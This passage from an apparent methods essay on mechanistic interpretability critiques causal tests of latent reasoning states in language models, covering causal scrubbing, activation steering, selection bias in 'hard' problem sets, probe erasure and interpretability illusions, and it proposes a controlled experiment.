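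Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, extends the idea to whole hypotheses. A hypothesis about a component implies that some inputs are equivalent for it. For example, if a component only computes whether the first number exceeds 3, an input that begins with 5 should be equivalent to one that begins with 8. The test replaces the component's activation with one from a random equivalent input, does the same throughout the network, and measures the network's performance. If the hypothesis is correct, performance should not drop.

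In a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, the most specific hypothesis preserved 72% of the performance, where 0% is the loss with shuffled answers. Two less specific hypotheses preserved 84% and 88%. In a network that continues repeated sequences, the first hypothesis preserved only 35%, and a revised one preserved 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the group stopped working on interpretability partly because of such results.

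Redwood's researchers resample activations, instead of setting them to zero or to their average, because a resampled activation keeps all the usual properties of that component's output except its connection to the current input. This is very close to a time shuffle of labels carried out inside the network. Each step receives an activation, rather than a label, from some other step, and the network continues computing with it.

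| | State-swap ablation | Resampling by state |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher exchanges | Labels or maps | Activations |
| What runs again | The fitted maps | The network |
| Where an effect appears | Error in predicting a recording | The text and the answer |
| Expected result if the network uses the states | None in particular | Exchanges between states change the text more than exchanges within a state |

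Exchanging whole activations would be too crude for reasoning traces, because two sentences in the same state may concern different problems. Inserting one sentence's activation into the other's trace could then ruin the answer even if the states were real. The experimenter should replace only the part of the activation that differs between states. The average activations of K states differ along at most K − 1 directions, so four states require changing at most three. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers such cases under the name "distributed interchange interventions".

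Redwood's method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together. If every state coincided with a position in the trace, a hypothesis about states would pass even if the network used only position.

### Harrasse and colleagues also steered a network

The second experiment that Harrasse and colleagues call causal does change a running network. They took the switching model of a distilled network and used it to steer the base network as it wrote, a procedure they call policy transplantation. Every 20 tokens, it does the following:

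1. Compress the base network's current activation with the distilled network's encoder, and find the state with the nearest centroid.
2. Look up the most likely next state in the distilled network's transition table.
3. Compute the next vector that the fitted model expects, averaged over all possible next states. Compute it again with the most likely state weighted about 3,000 times more heavily.
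4. Convert the difference between the two into a change in the activation, rescale it to a fixed length, and add it.

The length is 8 unless the activation is shorter than 10. The test problems were ones the base network had failed in all eight unsteered tries, so the score without steering is zero by construction.

| Base network | Benchmark | Problems | Solved in at least one of eight steered tries |
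|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 28% |

This is the right kind of experiment for the claim, but its details cast doubt on whether the nudge transplants a way of reasoning. The most likely next state is usually the current one. On GSM8K, the two distilled networks stayed in their states with a probability of about 0.8 at the layers used for steering. The nudge therefore mostly pushes the base network to stay in whatever state the encoder assigns it, rather than move through a sequence of stages.

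The rescaling also discards the size of the nudge that the fitted model implies. In the "halve" and "add two" system, from z = 2 in state 1, the expected next value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3. Favouring state 1 makes it 1.0, a change of −0.3. If state 1 continued with probability 0.99, the change would be −0.03, but after rescaling both nudges would be equally strong.

They also applied the nudge at the last layer of each network. If it altered that layer's output, as such code usually does, no later layer processed it. It could then only shift the probabilities of one token in every 20, and the network would continue as usual from whichever token it drew. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) shows the effect of depth in a two-layer network trained on a synthetic task with eight latent states. In versions trained to keep a written rationale and the conclusion consistent, replacing the rationale's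 activations after the first layer redirected the conclusion in 73% to 89% of cases. Replacing them after the second layer had no effect, because no remaining computation could carry the change to the conclusion.

A different token can still matter a great deal, since one well-placed "Wait" may lead a network to check its work. But the experiment would then show that occasional changes of wording help, which is a weaker claim than saying that the base network has adopted the other network's dynamics.

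### Many of the chosen problems may have been solvable anyway

The more serious difficulty is how the problems were chosen. A network that fails eight times may be unable to solve a problem, or it may have been unlucky. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance of at least one success in k tries, known as pass@k, when each try succeeds with probability p:

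1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance of selection is (1 − p)⁸, and the chance of a success in eight fresh tries is one minus that.

| Success rate per try | Chance of failing all eight and being selected | Chance of success in eight fresh, unsteered tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 34% |
| 10% | 43% | 57% |
| 20% | 17% | 83% |

A problem that the base network solves once in 20 tries has a 66% chance of entering the "hard" set, and a 34% chance of looking rescued if the experimenters simply repeat the tries. Success rates of 3% to 11% per try would reproduce the full range of reported results, from 22% to 60%, without any steering. If the success rates of a large pool of problems were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the base network would solve 47% of the selected ones in a second round of tries. The real baseline isn't zero, though it could be much lower than 47% because some of these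 problems may be far beyond the base network.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) avoids this error in a study of training. It selects problems using eight tries each, then measures them all again with 128 new tries and uses the second measurement as the baseline. The same fix here would take only 2,040 responses, eight new tries for each of the 255 problems in the six settings.

Fresh tries alone wouldn't show that the states matter, since any disturbance might help. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that adding random noise to activations noticeably changed how often a network wrote "Wait", and that the output stayed coherent but contained more backtracking. A disturbance could also make the eight tries more varied, which raises the chance that one succeeds even if the average try gets worse. The experimenters should also report the success rate per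 try.

Random nudges of equal length would test for this. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) used this control when adding a reasoning vector from a language model to networks that also process images. For Qwen2.5-VL, average accuracy was 66.6% with no vector, 68.3% with the reasoning vector and 66.4% with a random one. For InternVL2.5, random vectors lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.1%. Random nudges can evidently help, hurt or do nothing, depending on the network and the task, so researchers have to measure their effect each time.

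The most informative control would use nudges from shuffled states. The encoder, the maps, the decoder and the length would stay the same, but each centroid would get another state's map and row of the transition table. This would apply the state-swap ablation to a running network. If the shuffled nudges rescued as many problems as the original ones, the match between states and maps would contribute nothing to the improvement.

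Harrasse and colleagues report none of these three controls. Another of their results suggests that the nudge does something other than pass on the distilled network's reasoning. The nudged base network solved 60% of the hard GSM8K problems, while in a separate experiment on what they describe as the same problems, the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a correct answer among its candidates for 44%. A copy of the distilled network's dynamics is unlikely to outperform the distilled network itself, although the two experiments may have generated different numbers of answers.

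That separate experiment tested PrefixGuard, a way of using the states to choose between partial answers. The distilled network starts four answers, and PrefixGuard scores them after a quarter of the token budget, partly by how long each has spent in states associated with failure. It continues the best one, generates some new answers, and picks a final answer from these. PrefixGuard was more accurate than majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, and by 4.5 points on average across all 12. The states may well help to predict failure, although the score also depends on other things. But a state can be a symptom of failure without causing it, so PrefixGuard would be just as useful if the network never used the states.

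### Interventions on the network can mislead too

A common way to test whether a network uses some quantity is to find the direction in activation space from which a probe reads it, delete that direction while the network runs, and see whether the network gets worse. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang shows that this deletion usually leaves the quantity in the activations. In every case he checked, a new probe trained after the deletion matched the original probe's accuracy.

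Suppose a network stores the same bit y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate disables that probe, but a new one can read the second copy. The network's performance collapses if it reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second. The experimenter can't tell from either result whether the network needs y.

Jiang then deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until probes could no longer recover the quantity or he reached a limit. He tested this on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two pretrained networks he had fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Deleting a single direction had lowered Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on average and Mamba's by almost nothing, which led to the conclusion that the quantity was unused. The fuller erasure led to the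 opposite conclusion, that it was essential, because it removed 71% of Pythia's advantage over guessing and 89% of Mamba's, while deleting equally many random directions removed less than 3%.

These figures are rough. The erasure was seldom complete in the pretrained networks, so the losses are lower bounds, and Pythia's loss had a standard deviation of 0.35 across training runs. One of the small networks was an exception. It still solved the task after 23 deletions had reduced a new probe to chance. It may have stored the quantity in a form that linear probes can't read.

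Redundancy can also hide a real effect. When an experimenter disables one component, others that are normally inactive may take over, so the output hardly changes. A reasoning network's own text is another backup. If an experimenter changes the network's state at the end of one sentence, the network can presumably recover the lost information from the earlier sentences.

The opposite error is to change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second is always 0, but any other value would change the output. So the network's output never depends on the state.

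Now the experimenter patches along the diagonal between the two coordinates, which means giving a state-2 activation the diagonal component of a state-1 activation. The patch adds (1, 1) to the state-2 activation (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes as if the network used the state. Makelov and colleagues call the second coordinate a dormant pathway. They found such cases in real networks, mainly in the layers that process each token separately, and consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

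Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the examples from real networks to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Even with this dispute unsettled, an experimenter can avoid the worst of the problem for discovered states by changing activations only along directions in which the states naturally differ. In the example, that would turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0), and the output would correctly stay the same.

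### An experiment on use

A researcher could combine these methods as follows:

1. Fit a switching model to the distilled network's traces at a middle layer, labelling each step from the current and earlier steps only. Then freeze it.
2. Take new questions at random, without selecting for earlier failures. Let the network write to the end of a randomly chosen sentence.
3. Change the part of the activation that differs between states, and let the network continue. Start again from the same point for each condition in the table below.
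4. Label the sentences that follow. At the layer of the change, their activations depend only on the text, so the inserted vector can't leak into the labels directly.
5. Have an annotator who sees only the text classify the next sentence, and check the final answer.

| Condition | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Fresh continuation, no change | Chance differences between tries |
| State part from another step in the same state | Damage done by any replacement |
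| State part from a step in a different state | None: this is the test |
| Random change of the same length | Sensitivity to any disturbance of that size |
| Change computed from labels shuffled within each position, at the same length | Position in the trace |

The last control reuses the within-position shuffle, which preserves only the states' differences by position. A further control could make the same change at other tokens. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) includes such a placebo, comparing patches at reasoning tokens with patches at the same number of random tokens elsewhere. However, it records every negative effect as zero, so noise alone would produce a positive average. The researcher should keep the negative values to avoid this bias.

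In the system with "halve" and "add two", the fitted model predicts that 10% of sentences that follow state 1 will be in state 2, compared with 80% of those that follow state 2. Moving the network from state 1 to state 2 should therefore raise the share towards 80%, though probably not all the way, because the earlier text still indicates state 1. About 80 questions per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100.

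A second part of the experiment would erase the state information, as in *Refit the Probe*, and compare the damage with the damage from erasing random directions. This would help to interpret a finding that changing the state has no effect.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only changes to a different state shift the text, and in the forecast direction | The network uses what the states track |
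| Random changes or same-state replacements shift it as much | The network is merely sensitive to disturbance |
| The position control shifts it as much | The network uses position, or something tied to it |
| No change has an effect, and a new probe can still read the state after erasure | Undecided, because a second copy may be in use |
| No change has an effect, no probe can read the state after erasure, and the network works as before | Strong evidence against use at that layer, at least in linear form |

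The same data could show whether the state-swap drop indicates that the network uses the states. Five states form ten pairs. For each pair, the researcher would measure the drop from exchanging the two maps and the shift in the text from exchanging the two states inside the network. Computing the drop only on steps with similar activations would keep extrapolation from inflating it. If the pairs with larger drops also produced larger shifts, and this held in several networks, analysts could use the map exchange, which is easier to run, to choose which states to test inside the network.
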